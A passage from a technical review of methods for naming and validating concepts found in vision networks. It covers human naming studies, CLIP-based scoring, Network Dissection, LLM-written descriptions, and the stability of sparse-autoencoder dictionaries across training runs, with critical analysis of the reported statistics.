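The encoder counts "stripes" and "zebra" as partly the same, so nobody has to decide whether to merge them. But the score then depends on what the encoder treats as similar, which may be the topic more than the exact meaning. The score also needs a baseline, because descriptions of two unrelated concepts will rarely have a similarity of 0. The medians of 0.43 to 0.52 that Colin and colleagues report for their six models are therefore hard to judge on their own. As in their clicking task, there is little data on each concept, with only about three descriptions each.

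People can agree on a description that doesn't fit, so Colin and colleagues also measured plausibility. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which can score how well an image and a text match because it represents both in one shared space. They cropped a small square around the most active point in each of the nine top images and averaged CLIP's similarity scores between the description and the crops. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images from other concepts averaged 0.19, which serves as the chance level.

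This score reflects the biases of the outside model used to compute it. CLIP learned from captions, and people who write captions mention zebras far more often than diagonal edges or blur. An accurate description of a texture may therefore score lower than a loose description of an object. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has biases and argue that using the same scorer for every model keeps them constant. That only helps if the models have similar kinds of concepts. A scorer that scores textures too low will put a model with more texture concepts than the others at a disadvantage.

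The scorer is also the same version of CLIP as one of the six models tested, which could bias the scores towards that model's concepts. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-text models, and the new scores had rank correlations of between 0.74 and 0.94 with the original ones. So the results don't depend on one CLIP model, though all seven scorers were trained to match images with text and may share the same weaknesses.

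The plausibility score also can't show that a name is too broad, even with a better scorer, because it uses only top images. If a concept is a dog's ear, "dog" fits all nine crops. We would need images of dogs on which the concept is inactive to see that the name is too broad.

### Names from labelled images

Collecting descriptions from people is slow, and a dictionary can hold thousands of concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated the naming by reusing labels that people had already attached to images. They combined several datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels they apply to. Network Dissection then names each unit in five steps:

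1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above that level.
4. For each label, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
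5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, only about 8% of each needs to overlap. The threshold also makes labels that cover a lot of the image harder to match. When a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels and a label covers more than an eighth of them, the IoU can't reach 0.04 even if every marked pixel is inside the labelled area. Zhou and colleagues found that moving the threshold changes how many units get a name but not how networks rank.

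The automatic labels were also checked against people's descriptions, using AlexNet, an early image classifier. Three raters described the top image patches of each unit. Raters then judged the best description valid for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. For these units, raters saw the patches with either the human description or the automatic label, without knowing which, and voted on whether it fitted most of the patches.

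In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic texture labels. The comparison favours the human descriptions, because it includes only units whose human descriptions raters had already approved. It probably also raises the acceptance rate for automatic labels, since it leaves out the units that people could not describe.

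For one unit, Network Dissection assigned the label "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines". Both labels could fit the same top patches, and we would need images of window blinds or stacked planks to find out which describes the unit better. Broden, like the part labels in the previous section, lacks concepts that nobody labelled.

Still, checking a label against a whole dataset can reveal problems that the top images don't show. The researchers randomly rotated the directions in one layer, which keeps the layer's information intact but mixes the units together. After the rotation, the number of different labels that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. The top images for one mixed direction consistently showed heads, but over the full dataset that direction matched the "head" label less well than the best original unit did.

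### Names from a vocabulary

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, names what a unit in a vision network responds to without needing labelled pixels. It runs a set of photographs through the network and records how strongly each one activates the unit. CLIP scores how well each photograph matches each word in a long list, and the unit gets the word whose scores follow its activations most closely.

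In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of this matching. They crop the images that strongly activate a neuron, group similar crops, and choose the two phrases with the highest average CLIP similarity to each group. This is almost the same calculation as the plausibility score, so using plausibility to evaluate names chosen this way would be circular.

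In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) name concepts without inspecting photographs. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations, so the SAE's concept directions lie in the same space as CLIP's representations of words. They then name each concept with the word closest to its direction, chosen from the 20,000 most frequent English words. This is quick, but it only works for networks that represent images and text in the same space.

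Rao and colleagues then changed the word list but kept the concepts the same. Two concepts had been named "bridge", although the top images for one showed arch bridges and those for the other showed suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each concept got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge respectively. Likewise, two concepts named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a longer list, and "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was removed.

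The directions and the top images were the same throughout, so a change of name doesn't mean that the concept has changed. Two concepts with the same name aren't necessarily duplicates. The method always returns the nearest word, however far away it is, so getting a name is no evidence that a concept is nameable. The distance gives some indication of whether the name fits, because Rao and colleagues found that names tend to be more accurate when the word is closer to the direction. But a poor match can mean that people wouldn't understand the concept, or only that the right word is missing from the list.

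They also tested the names on scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes, which served as the word list. For each photograph, they compared the attributes that the concepts predicted with the labelled ones. The overlap (the number of attributes in both lists divided by the number in either) averaged about 18%. Matching the photographs directly to the attributes with CLIP gave only 22%, so most of the errors probably come from CLIP or the labels, not from the naming step.

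### Descriptions from a language model

A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can describe a concept without a word list. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 images that activate a concept and images that don't, and had it describe the difference. They then tested the description by asking GPT-4.1 whether it applied to each of a new set of images, with up to 100 active and up to 100 inactive.

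They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of active images that get a "yes"). They tested SAE concepts on computer-generated faces, tissue samples from cancer patients, and satellite images. With the best settings, the average F1 was about 67% for faces, 70% for tissue, and 71% for satellite images.

Meissen and colleagues give 50% as the level for random answers, but a description broad enough to fit every image would have an F1 of 67%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. F1 alone therefore can't show that these descriptions are any good. The average precision is more informative. In one run on satellite images it was 72%, with a recall of 71%, so the descriptions helped to separate active from inactive images.

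Precision would be much lower across all images than in the test, which uses equal numbers of images where the feature is active and inactive. The SAE for satellite images has 512 features, about 20 of which are active on each image, so a typical feature is active on around 4% of images. At the same error rates, only about one "yes" in ten would be correct. Such a description may still give a fair idea of the concept, but someone who used it to search for images on which the concept is active would find mostly wrong ones.

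Using only the most strongly activating images as examples lowered F1 by about six points on both tissue and satellite images, compared with sampling from a wider range of activations. For example, one tissue concept seemed to stand for weak staining but was most active on empty slides, so a description based on those slides would miss what the concept usually responds to.

The researchers also ran the method on 14 facial attributes whose correct names they knew. They trained a direction for each attribute and had GPT-4.1 name it. The generated names had an average F1 of 85%, compared with 88% for the true names. The true names fall short of 100% because the directions are imperfect detectors. Most of the generated names were right or close, but "red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

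Wrong names like these can still score well if they pick out mostly the same images as the right ones, as Meissen and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, people whose dark hair is visible aren't wearing head coverings. A better test would include images that fit only one of the names, such as bareheaded people with blonde hair. Using GPT-4.1 to both write and judge the descriptions could hide other errors, but the scores were similar when a different model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the descriptions of faces and GPT-4.1 judged them.

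### Generating images from a name

Ji and colleagues test a neuron's name by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the resulting pictures activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. One neuron had two candidate names, both of which came from images that strongly activate it. Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" activated the neuron 98% of the time, while pictures generated from "small round beards" activated it only 26% of the time.

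For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, pictures generated from Network Dissection's names activated the named neuron 45% of the time. For CLIP-Dissect, the rate was 55% or 58%, depending on the word list. Both methods' rates are far above the 1% we would expect from ordinary photographs, but roughly half of the pictures still didn't activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues report 86% for their own method, but this isn't a fair comparison because they discard names with below-average rates before averaging. Without that step, their rate is 73%. They also skip neurons that show no clear preference for particular images.

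The image generator may have caused some of the failures. For a network trained on satellite images, CLIP-Dissect's rate was only 43%, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial photographs. A neuron that does not respond to an unrealistic picture of a river might respond to a real photograph of one.

Names that are too narrow also pass the test. If a neuron detects horizontal lines, pictures of crosswalks will activate it, so "crosswalk" passes. The test that Meissen and colleagues use can detect this mistake if the new images include other things with horizontal lines. The judge would answer "no" for images of window blinds that activate the neuron, and recall would fall.

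## Whether visually consistent concepts are also nameable

A concept that looks the same across images may still lack a name that people share. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to test both properties on the same concepts, and few studies have done that.

### Clear themes with competing names

ACE finds concepts by clustering image segments. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues tested these concepts by showing 30 people six images at a time and asking which one did not belong. People chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

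In a second experiment, also with 30 people, each question showed four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class. People picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, and then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They may all have noticed the same thing and disagreed only about how much of it the concept covers.

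The 99% and the 56% aren't directly comparable, since an intruder question has six possible answers and a naming question has thousands. Still, people recognised the themes almost perfectly but disagreed over the names. The experiments can't show whether more consistent concepts are easier to name, because people found nearly every intruder. Testing this would require some concepts with unclear themes, but ACE discards badly fitting segments before anyone sees them.

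Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) found nearly the reverse pattern in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*. Their method finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, keeps those that affect the output most, and splits any that mix several themes. They masked each image so that only the most active fifth was visible. Thirty people answered ten intruder questions with five images each and were right 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The same people labelled concepts from three masked images, and the researchers report that every label was accurate. Participants also judged labels that others had written, and on each question more than 91% agreed with the label.

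Agreement was lowest for concepts from dog breeds, because people disagreed about which animal they were looking at. It can be hard to tell which animal a patch of fur belongs to, even when the patch looks the same in every image.

Naming probably looked easier here because people only had to agree with a label someone else had chosen. A person who would have written "head" may well accept "face". O'Mahony and colleagues used the same lenient test with eight participants, who judged four labels each and agreed in 31 of 32 answers (97%).

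A naming score depends heavily on the task used to measure it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* by using the same task to measure both visual consistency and nameability. In one version, people see a few images from a group that a network has formed, then decide which new images belong to it. In the other, they see a short description instead of the example images. If people sort, say, 90% of new images correctly from the examples but only 65% from the description, the group has a theme that the description doesn't convey. The description may be poor, so a researcher would want to try several before concluding that the theme has no name.

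### Rating the images and the name together

Rao and colleagues asked people to rate both properties for 15 of the SAE features the researchers had named and for nine single CLIP neurons named by CLIP-Dissect. Some of the names matched their concepts closely and others poorly. For each concept, 22 people saw the assigned word and twelve images, the top four from each of three datasets. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a theme and whether the word described it.

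The SAE features got higher consistency ratings than the neurons. Consistency fell as the match between a concept and its word got worse. Most of the consistent SAE features had names that people considered accurate, but some consistent concepts had bad names. Rao and colleagues suggest that the word list was too small, which is plausible given how much the names changed when they edited the list.

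The evidence that the two properties go together is weaker than it looks, because the questionnaire creates part of the link. People could answer "not applicable" to the question about the name if they found no common theme, and a worked example included an instruction to do so. A concept without a visible theme was therefore very unlikely to get a high rating for its name. People also saw the word while judging the images. Someone who reads "window" next to twelve photographs will look for windows, so a fitting name can raise the consistency rating and a misleading one can lower it. A better design would have had one group rate the images without the word and another group rate the word.

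CLIP learned from images with captions, so it may have fewer visually consistent concepts that have no name than a network that learned from images alone.

### Comparing two methods

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested visual consistency with tasks that had right answers, and asked people to name the concepts themselves. They compared two kinds of image classifier that learn a small set of concepts during training, their own LCBM and the older BotCL. Each of 72 people answered 18 questions, nine about each method.

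In the first task, people looked for the intruder among five images. In the second, they saw four images of a concept and chose which other image belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts of the same model. In the third, they named a concept in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they couldn't. A sentence encoder then measured how similar the names were.

LCBM did better on all three measures. Its largest leads were 25% on intruders, 64% on completing the set and 0.35 in the similarity of the names. Its concepts looked more consistent and also got more similar names, but this compares only two methods on a small number of concepts. It doesn't show that the more consistent concepts within either method were the ones that people could name.

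People can spot the image that doesn't fit a concept without agreeing on the concept's name. De Santis and colleagues note that, in one of their example questions, people could identify the intruder either as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat. Both reasons lead to the correct answer, but when asked to name the concept, one person might write "mammals" and another "light fur".

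De Santis and colleagues don't say whether the similarity score included the "no pattern" answers. If it did, a concept that nobody could name would be scored as perfect agreement. If BotCL's less consistent concepts drew more of these answers, including them would have made LCBM's lead look smaller than it was.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues ran the largest study of both properties. They tested two supervised transformers, trained on images with category labels, and four general-purpose foundation models, trained on large image collections. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text. The supervised ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are all about the same size.

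The concepts were the SAE features from each model's last layer that contributed most to classifying a fixed set of images. About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the practice trials and attention checks. The analysis covers their 13,400 responses, of which 4,470 are written descriptions and the rest are clicks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, an extended abstract on the clicking task by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports 228 participants for that task.

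For the descriptions, the researchers sorted each model's features into ten groups by localizability and drew about 30 from each group. The roughly 300 features per model range from very easy to very hard to locate, and the early experiments lacked this spread. People saw the same material as in the clicking task.

The researchers call nameability "semanticity" and measure it by plausibility (how well descriptions fit the top images) and agreement (how similar the descriptions are). The first three rows of the table give medians, and localizability is scored from 0 to 100.

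| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B scores higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility scores are close together, but the gaps are larger relative to chance, which is 0.19. ViT-S scores 0.084 above chance and SigLIP scores 0.063 above it. CLIP and SigLIP learned from text, but people agree less when describing their features than when describing those of DINOv3, which was trained without captions.

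The quality of the SAEs doesn't explain the ranking. SigLIP's SAE explains the most variance in the activations, about 90%, yet people did badly on its features. The SAEs for the two supervised models both explain about 72%, but those models differ by almost six points in localizability.

DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scores 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability and somewhat higher on agreement, but almost the same on plausibility. People could locate its features much more accurately, but their descriptions fit the images hardly any better. The two models also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute these results to local features alone.

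### What correlations between six models can show

Across the six models, localizability correlates with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. Plausibility and agreement correlate at 0.80, just short of statistical significance. Colin and colleagues conclude that the pointing and describing tasks probably measure the same stable property of a model, and that either may be enough on its own in future studies.

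The evidence for this is thin. With only six data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Much of the pattern also comes from the gap between the two supervised models and the rest. If we recompute the correlations from the table for the four foundation models alone, localizability correlates at about 0.75 with plausibility and 0.61 with agreement, and plausibility and agreement are uncorrelated. Four points are too few to establish anything, but the evidence doesn't justify dropping one of the tasks when comparing foundation models.

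The same caution applies to the result that capability and interpretability are unrelated. With six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance on segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) was −0.77. Colin and colleagues treat this as no relationship, but a fairly strong negative one would fit the data just as well.

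There is also a more basic limit. A correlation between models doesn't have to hold between the concepts inside a model, as two invented models with three concepts each show:

| | Localizability | Nameability | Medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Within each model, the concepts that are easiest to locate are the hardest to name. The two properties seem to go together when the models are compared, because Model A has the better median on both, but using that comparison to predict which concepts people can name would put them in reverse order.

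Colin and colleagues give examples of features of all four kinds, including some that people located accurately but described badly and some that they described well but could not locate. For instance, the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect the edge of a blurred background would be easier to locate than to name. A concept like "underwater scene" is easy to name but could be active almost anywhere in the picture. Colin and colleagues' examples prove that such features exist but do not show how common they are.

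About 1,800 features have both kinds of score, so it would be possible to calculate the correlation across single concepts. Colin and colleagues don't report it, and it would be hard to interpret because there are so few responses per feature. The resulting noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between concepts. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.5, we would observe a correlation of only about 0.31. To find out whether people can name the concepts they can locate, researchers would have to collect many more responses per concept, even if that meant testing fewer concepts.

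### Confidence is a poor guide

People who described a feature also rated their confidence. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. SigLIP did about as badly on those measures but had the lowest average confidence, 3.38. The six averages are so close that DINOv2's first place means little. More importantly, people were about equally confident whether or not they understood a model's features. Confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

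The paper also shows individual features that people named confidently but wrongly, and others that they named correctly but with little confidence. People may make the confident mistakes because the top images share something more obvious than the feature, like the basketball games around the jerseys. The visual consistency of the images would then lead people to the wrong name.

The ratings that Rao and colleagues collected may have the same weakness, because nobody checked whether people could recognise the theme in a new image.

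### Does the result depend on CLIP?

The supervised ViT-B beat the four foundation models and SigLIP came last, whether the plausibility scores came from CLIP or from any of the six other image-text models. This held even when SigLIP was the scorer, so a bias towards the scorer's own features can't explain the main result. CLIP's rank is less stable, falling from third with the original scorer to fifth with BLIP, the scorer that agrees least with the original. In the full results, the rank correlations between the original and new scores range from 0.70 to 0.91, slightly lower than the 0.74 to 0.94 given in the paper's text.

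The supervised models stayed ahead and SigLIP stayed last when the scorer was given full images instead of crops. Crop size could also matter because each crop is a square that covers about 18% of the image, so it may miss most of a concept that is spread over the whole picture.

The agreement score doesn't use an image-text model, yet it has almost the same correlation with localizability as plausibility does. This is probably the best reason to think that the link between locating and describing isn't an effect of CLIP.

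### Small active areas and human categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain both sets of scores. The strongest was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer score,

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if every pixel is equally active and 1 if only one pixel is active. On a heatmap with 100 pixels, four equally active ones give (10 − 2) / 9 = 0.89, and 25 give (10 − 5) / 9 = 0.56.

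Across the six models, locality correlates with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, since a small hot spot on a heatmap shows people what to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the active areas have in common. But that explanation is partly about the heatmaps rather than the concepts. A concept that fills the picture, such as a wooden texture, may be clear to people and still get a heatmap that doesn't help them. To separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the concept, a researcher could have people describe the same features without heatmaps and see whether the correlations with locality weaken.

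The second property was agreement with people about which things are broadly similar. People see three images and pick the odd one out, and a model scores a point when it picks the same one. Random guessing would score 33%. When the images show very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, the extended abstract by Colin and colleagues reports scores from 40.8% for SigLIP to 50.7% for CLIP. These scores correlated at 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with plausibility. On a second dataset of judgments, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60, and neither was significant.

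Agreement between models and people on finer distinctions, such as how similar two butterfly species are, was not significantly linked to any of the three measures. Neither was their reliance on the same parts of an image. Colin and colleagues therefore suggest that people understand a model's features better when the model groups things into the same broad categories as people do. Supervised training might encourage this, because its labels are categories that people chose and named.

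The link between broad similarity and agreement between descriptions is doubtful. The full paper gives 0.85, the same figure as for plausibility, but the model scores in the abstract and in the table above give only about 0.58. CLIP, for example, has the highest score on broad similarity but one of the lowest on agreement.

The paper also calls these values rank correlations, but most of them can't be. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation can't fall between 0.89 and 0.94, so 0.91 must be an ordinary correlation, which one or two extreme models can dominate. If we rank the models, the correlation between broad similarity and localizability falls from 0.84 to 0.77 and is no longer significant.

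The researchers tested 33 correlations between the three measures and properties of the models, including those in the appendices, and seven were significant. We would expect one or two by chance, so the pattern is probably not due to chance alone, although tests on the same six models aren't independent. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may be correlated across these models, in which case only one of them might matter. Training the same network twice, with and without an objective that favours local features, would show whether locality itself makes concepts easier to locate and to name.

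## Testing whether a concept returns when extraction is repeated

Researchers test recurrence, the second meaning of "stability", by extracting concepts from the same layer at least twice and changing something between runs. They then pair concepts across the resulting dictionaries and score how similar the concepts in each pair are. The score depends heavily on what they change and how they pair the concepts.

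### What to change between runs

When training an SAE, a researcher can vary the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the sample of images. For concepts that people define by choosing example images, the researcher can also vary those examples.

If two runs start from different weights and end with the same concept, the concept probably comes from the data. If they start from the same weights but use the examples in a different order, finding the same concept shows only that it is robust to noise in training. Repeating extraction on a new sample of images tests whether the concept depends on particular photographs.

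Researchers often report only that they used "different seeds", without saying what changed between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compared the designs of three well-known studies. Two changed the starting weights and kept the order of the examples fixed. The third, the 2025 study by Fel and colleagues, changed the order but started its new type of SAE from the same dictionary every time, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the other two.

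### Pairing the concepts

Concepts in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, so concept 12 in one run need not correspond to concept 12 in the next. Researchers therefore compute the cosine similarity c(i, j) between every direction i in the first dictionary and every direction j in the second, and use these values to match the concepts.

Take two invented dictionaries with three concepts each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
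|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each concept in A the most similar concept in B, even if another concept has already taken it:

N = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i, j)

where m is the number of concepts. A1 and A2 both choose B1, and A3 chooses B3, so N = (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.68. Nothing in A chose B2. The result also depends on the direction of the search. If the concepts in B do the choosing, the average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.67.

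One-to-one matching uses each concept once and picks the pairing π with the highest total:

S = max over π of (1/m) Σᵢ c(i, π(i))

The best pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives a mean of (0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.65. It does not use the highest value in the table, which is for A1 and B1, because matching those two would pair A2 with B2 at 0.2 and lower the mean to 0.47. With thousands of concepts, nobody can try every pairing, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. Some researchers report the distance 1 − S instead, so that lower is better.

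The third measure is the share of matched pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. With one-to-one matching, two of the three pairs are above 0.5, but only one is above 0.82. With nearest-neighbour matching, two would still be above 0.82.

On real dictionaries, the two kinds of matching often give similar averages because both pair most concepts with their nearest neighbour. The averages differ more when one dictionary has a broad concept that the other splits into several narrow ones.

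### What an average of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest codes for each patch, on DINOv2 activations. Four runs with different seeds gave a one-to-one average of around 0.5. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the concepts return and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones.

The average alone doesn't show this, as three invented sets of 100 pairs make clear:

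| Similarity of the pairs | Average | Pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at 1 and 50 at 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70 at 0.71 and 30 at 0.01 | 0.5 | 70 |

Half the concepts in the first set return exactly, while none in the second set do, though each has a weakly similar counterpart. We would need the full distribution of similarities to tell which set is closer to the truth.

Even unrelated directions score above zero, because matching picks the best of many candidates. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.12 to the nearest of 2,000 other random directions. An average similarity of 0.5 is well above that, but less than halfway from chance to a perfect match.

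### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues blamed the instability on the freedom of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including where no image ever produces an activation, so a small change in the data or the starting weights can send it somewhere else. Their archetypal SAE only allows directions that are weighted averages of real activations. They cluster the activations with k-means, stack the cluster centres as the rows of a table C, and set

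D = WC

where each row of W holds weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The SAE learns W, and C stays fixed. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a small, limited distance away from its average.

With 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, the relaxed version reached a stability of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for the TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance in the activations. Two variants of NMF were just as stable as the relaxed version but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

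Brzozowski and Chung argue that the gain comes from initialization. The published code initializes W so that every direction lies exactly on a cluster centre. Two runs with the same centres therefore start with identical dictionaries, and their agreement after training may only mean that neither dictionary changed much. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions, so any agreement between them had to come from training.

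They tested this with the notebook that Fel and colleagues had published, which uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. They trained an ordinary SAE from the shared cluster centres and compared it with the other two (lower distances mean more similar dictionaries):

| SAE | Start | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
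| Ordinary | Shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable of the three. In this setting, the archetypal constraint made the dictionaries less alike and slightly worse at reconstruction. The order was the same on a small language model, Pythia-160m.

Starting runs from the same point makes a result reproducible, as reusing a seed does, but it provides little evidence that the concepts belong to the vision network. Such evidence requires runs that start apart and converge, which Brzozowski and Chung call stabilization. They tracked the nearest-neighbour distance between runs during training on the language model Pythia-160m. For archetypal SAEs with random starting weights W, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs, it fell to 0.17.

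The critique makes a stronger case about the shared start than about the constraint itself. Its vision experiment covers a single class of images, and its convergence test used only a language model. That test also used 4,096 cluster centres, compared with 32,000 in the original study, so the learned directions may have had less room to move. Neither study tested whether archetypal SAEs converge from different starts on a vision network. A simple way to test this would be to change the random seed or the image sample for k-means, so that each run gets its own centres. Fel and colleagues also report that archetypal SAEs are better at separating objects in artificial collages, and the critique does not address that result.

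### Activations that are off-centre

Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem, with cosine similarity itself. It compares directions measured from zero, but a layer's activations often cluster around an average far from zero, so those in the cluster all lie in roughly the same direction.

Suppose the average activation of a two-neuron layer is (3, 3), and two cluster centres sit at (4, 3) and (3, 4). Relative to the average, they are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Measured from zero, their similarity is

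(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

so two unrelated concepts look almost identical. Subtracting the average first, which researchers call centring, fixes this.

On DINOv2, the average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 after it. Without centring, similarity scores therefore favour any method that keeps its directions close to the data, as archetypal SAEs do. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would include centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, so it is unclear whether the published scores are inflated. A bias of 0.3 probably couldn't produce a score of 0.927 on its own, but it could make a poor match look like a moderate one. The distances in the table above come from centred activations, so this bias doesn't affect the argument about the shared start.

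### Rare concepts and common ones

An average over the whole dictionary gives a concept that is active on a tenth of images the same weight as one that is almost never active. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, separated frequently active concepts from rarely active ones. They trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP. Each SAE had 4,096 concepts, and the average one-to-one similarity between runs was only 0.16.

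They then ranked the concepts in each run by "energy", a concept's average code over the whole dataset. The top 512 accounted for about 99% of the total energy. When they matched only these concepts, the similarity rose to 0.92.

If the top 512 average 0.92 and the whole dictionary averages 0.16, the other 3,584 can average no more than about 0.05, which means they barely returned. That is lower than we would expect from random directions, perhaps because the researchers allowed directions shorter than 1 and their formula doesn't correct for length.

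Energy depends on both how often a concept appears and how large its code is, so a concept with a code of 10 on 1% of images has the same energy as one with a code of 1 on 10%. It doesn't measure how much the network relies on a concept. The ranking still makes sense given how SAEs learn, because a direction that helps to rebuild many activations gets strong, steady updates during training, unlike one that helps with only a handful of images.

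Concepts that fail to return can still be meaningful. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many low-energy concepts with a clear theme, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. High-energy concepts included "red" and "two women". Someone using an SAE to look for a rare object, such as an unusual tumour, would be relying on the low-energy concepts, which change from run to run.

### Computing the codes more carefully

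*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the instability to the encoder. An SAE's encoder estimates all the codes for a patch in one quick step, often poorly. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these poor codes, and the errors may differ between runs.

To check the first part of this, the researchers generated artificial activations from known directions and codes. In the easiest case, a standard SAE recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the best codes separately for each activation raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the SAE's dictionary was poor and better codes hardly helped, so they concluded that the best codes for each activation have to be solved for during training.

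Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. For each activation x, it searches for the codes a ≥ 0 that minimize

½‖x − aD − b‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

where b is a constant offset and λ sets the penalty on the total size of the codes. The penalty makes most codes zero but also shrinks the others, so the method then recalculates the non-zero codes without it. Finally, it updates the dictionary, with another penalty on directions that are very similar and active at the same time.

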